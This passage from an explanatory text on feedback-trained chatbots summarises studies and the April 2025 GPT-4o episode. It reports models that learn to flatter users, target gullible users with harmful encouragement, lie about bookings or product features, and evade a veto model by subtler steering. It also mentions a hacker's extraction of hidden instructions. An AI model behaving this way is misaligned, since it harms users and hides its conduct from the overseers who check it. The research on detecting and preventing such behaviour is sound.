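| Advice | The user is unsure about trying something harmful | To leave out the risks, so that more users went ahead |
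| Politics | The user asks a question that reveals an opinion | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

The starting model had safety training and behaved well in nearly all of these conversations. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and then grew more extreme. It also appeared in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

At first, every simulated user rewarded the harmful replies. In the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues then made only some users "gameable", meaning they would reward harmful encouragement. When just 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions. It encouraged their harmful plans and gave everyone else proper advice.

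To see why such a small share is enough, suppose encouragement gains 1 point from a gameable user and loses 1 point from anyone else. A model that treats everyone alike would lose 0.96 points per user by encouraging them all. A model that can tell users apart gains 1 point from each gameable user by encouraging only them and loses nothing elsewhere, so training on the other 98% does not discourage the behavior. An operator who looked only at averages would find harmful replies in at most 2% of conversations.

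Here the system learns to exploit the weakness through training on users' honest feedback about what they like at the time, unlike in the deliberate attacks described earlier, which need someone to poison the votes.

Williams and colleagues tried two kinds of safeguard. Mixing standard safety data into each round had little effect, even when it made up 75% of the training data. The other safeguard was a second language model that vetoed harmful conversations before training. They tried versions of the veto that used a general prompt, a list of principles, or a five-point harm scale, and one that used vetoed replies as negative examples. These vetoes often reduced the harm, but no version worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, a veto stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead, which is harder for a checker to recognise.

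Standard tests detected little of the harmful behaviour. Scores on sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) and toxicity benchmarks often did not change, and with 2% gameable users they no longer differed from the original model's. Adding safety data improved the scores, but the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations remained. Another language model could identify the overt harm in the therapy and politics settings if it read conversations like those used in training, but it often missed the subtler behaviour in the other two settings.

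Williams and colleagues created the artificial gameable users with prompts that called for signs of gullibility or dependence on the therapist, although the result held when they removed the direct description. They call the advice setting unrealistic because its users enjoyed the harmful action and then rated the chatbot more highly. The conversations lasted only one or two turns. Training over as many as ten turns was too unstable to show significantly more harm, so the experiments do not test the argument about long horizons. They are strong evidence that a model can find and exploit weaknesses that some users already have, but they do not show people's preferences changing over several rounds.

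### Satisfied users and bad purchases

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem in a setting where they could calculate how good the advice was. A chatbot helps a simulated customer choose among three products. The chatbot can see every product's features, but the customer has to ask about them. The customer's true utility is 0 if they buy nothing and −1 if they buy a product that lacks the feature they need. Otherwise, it is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying \$500 when the cheapest suitable product costs \$400 gives 0.8.

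Liang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter chatbot on 10,000 comparisons between pairs of conversations. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model played the customer and made each comparison immediately after deciding what to buy. During training, the chatbot's satisfaction ratings rose steadily while true utility fell below zero, meaning that customers would on average have done better to buy nothing. In one conversation, the customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, and the chatbot claimed that two of the three televisions had it, although none did.

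The pattern also appeared in restaurant recommendations and course advice, and with both PPO and DPO. Unlike in the experiments by Williams and colleagues, the trained chatbot did worse than the original on general benchmarks, which covered false statements, sycophancy and privacy. Public benchmarks may therefore detect a general loss of honesty more easily than harm aimed at a few users.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

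OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided this behaviour was unacceptable, and it changed the model's hidden instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

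OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which VentureBeat (2025) dates to 29 April, attributes the model's sycophancy to too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) reports that the update combined several changes, including fresher data, a different use of the memory feature, and an additional reward based on thumbs up and thumbs down. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

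OpenAI calls this an early assessment. The votes are a plausible cause, but neither account shows how much they contributed or reports what happened when OpenAI trained without them. Fortune (2025) describes another possible factor, the model's hidden instructions. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the instructions before and after the rollback and found differences that could explain the flattery. However, OpenAI had rewritten the instructions as an emergency fix, so some of the differences may have been part of that fix.

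Before release, the update did well in offline tests, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but sycophancy was not on their list of things to check, and OpenAI had no release test for it. OpenAI launched the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B test used votes as one of its measures, so if the votes favoured flattery, the test repeated the error in the reward. Meta's version 12 passed several offline checks for much the same reason.

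Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune that the model clearly had different goals from the ones OpenAI wanted. He pointed out that OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, has a section against sycophancy. A written rule has little effect if the rewards favour breaking it and no release test measures whether the model follows it.

OpenAI then changed its release process so that problems with personality, honesty or reliability can block a launch even when A/B results are good. It committed to adding sycophancy tests, giving more weight to hands-on testing, announcing small updates, and sometimes letting volunteers try a version before release. In its first account, it also promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

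That last change could reduce flattery that people tire of. But a longer horizon also increases the reward available from making users dependent or easier to please, as the example of Bob shows. Long-term satisfaction is a safer target only if the operator also checks how the system achieves it.

The episode is evidence from real use that training that includes user votes can make a widely used model sycophantic. It provides little evidence about whether users' tastes changed, because the version was live for only a few days.

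### Asking other people, or asking later

The most direct remedy is to take the main reward from people other than the user. Williams and colleagues point out that a model normally knows nothing about the annotator who will judge its reply, so it can exploit only weaknesses that annotators share on average and cannot learn to target the most gullible 2%. This protection is weaker when annotators chat with the model themselves, as in Meta's interactive annotation, because the conversation reveals something about them.

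OpenAI's account gives this remedy some indirect support, since the trouble began after other changes weakened the main reward. But annotators have to be paid, and they cannot tell whether a booking went through or whether the advice suited the user's life. A confident falsehood can also mislead them, so they need to see the tool's actual results.

Another option is to ask users later, when they know how things turned out. In a simulation by Liang and colleagues, a language model generated the outcome of the customer's choice, such as whether the television really had 8K resolution, before the customer gave feedback. Both satisfaction and true utility rose during training, and the chatbot admitted when no product met the requirement. The method also improved both measures in a study with human participants. It works because the simulated outcome does not depend on what the chatbot claimed,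 so a false claim no longer earns a better rating.

This method suits shopping, because a product either has the feature or does not. An outcome such as a better relationship is much harder to simulate, and waiting for the real outcome would delay each round by weeks or months. Later feedback also corrects only false beliefs. If the system has changed what a person wants, that person may sincerely approve of the change and, like Bob, give a high rating no matter how long the operator waits.

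### Limiting the horizon and the influence

An operator can also limit how far ahead the training looks. *MONA* (2025) proposes training on the immediate reward plus an overseer's approval:

$$r = r^I + r^A$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. On the support desk, an expert could approve a clarifying question because it seems sensible, before anyone knows whether it worked. A strategy that works only through steps the overseer does not understand would receive no extra reward.

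IterPO and ArCHer also update one reply at a time, but they do not offer this protection. Their Q-functions learn from actual returns, so the Q-value of flattery rises if it leads to higher ratings five turns later. The drawback of approval is that the system can plan only as well as its overseer can judge. A single reply can still deceive the overseer, although *MONA* argues that such one-step exploits are easier to deal with.

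Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive created by an outer loop by moving agents between copies of the environment, so that another agent received the benefit of each one's investment. This reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma almost to the level of ordinary training, but it did not work well in the news recommender. A chatbot operator could do something similar by regularly reassigning users among the versions under test, but this would also hide good long-term effects, such as teaching customers to describe problems clearly.

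A penalty can target the change in preferences itself. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) compares simulated recommenders trained with and without such a penalty. The table shows how their recommendations score under three sets of preferences.

| Preferences used for scoring | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Those the user has at the time | 7.49 | 5.28 |
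| Those the user had at the start | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Those the user would have had with random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The penalty lowered engagement, as an operator would normally measure it, by 30%, but it made the recommendations good by users' original preferences instead of slightly bad. These figures apply when the system knows the preferences exactly. With estimated preferences, the unpenalised recommender scored 1.28 by original preferences instead of −0.08, so imperfect measurement made the harm look smaller.

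Penalising every change also has a drawback, because people often want a system to change them, as a tutor or a therapist does. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find a weakness in each.

| What the system maximises | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction at each moment | Rewards making users easier to please |
| Approval at the end | Ignores what users thought before the system changed them |
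| Approval by the user's initial preferences | Holds people to views they may outgrow |
| Approval by the preferences they would have had without the system | Gives up on helping people improve on that course |
| Satisfaction at each moment, with no influence allowed | May leave the system unable to do anything |
| Satisfaction with the current step only | Allows clickbait and prevents planning |
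| Approval by one "correct" set of preferences | Someone has to decide which set is correct |
| An outcome at least as good as inaction by every set of preferences the user could have | Often permits only inaction |

Carroll and colleagues developed the last objective to allow influence that is clearly good. A tutor could meet this objective if students were glad of the lessons both before and after taking them. Bob's two sets of preferences disagree completely, so the only acceptable policy is to leave him alone.

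Penalizing a system for changing people's preferences requires knowing how those preferences would have developed without it, which ordinary logs do not record. Microsoft's practice of keeping a small group of users on an older version suggests one way to estimate this. If an operator regularly asked both groups to rate the same fixed set of replies, a growing difference between their ratings would show that the new version was changing its users' tastes. This method would require surveys and delay the new version for some users, and it would miss any change that both versions cause.
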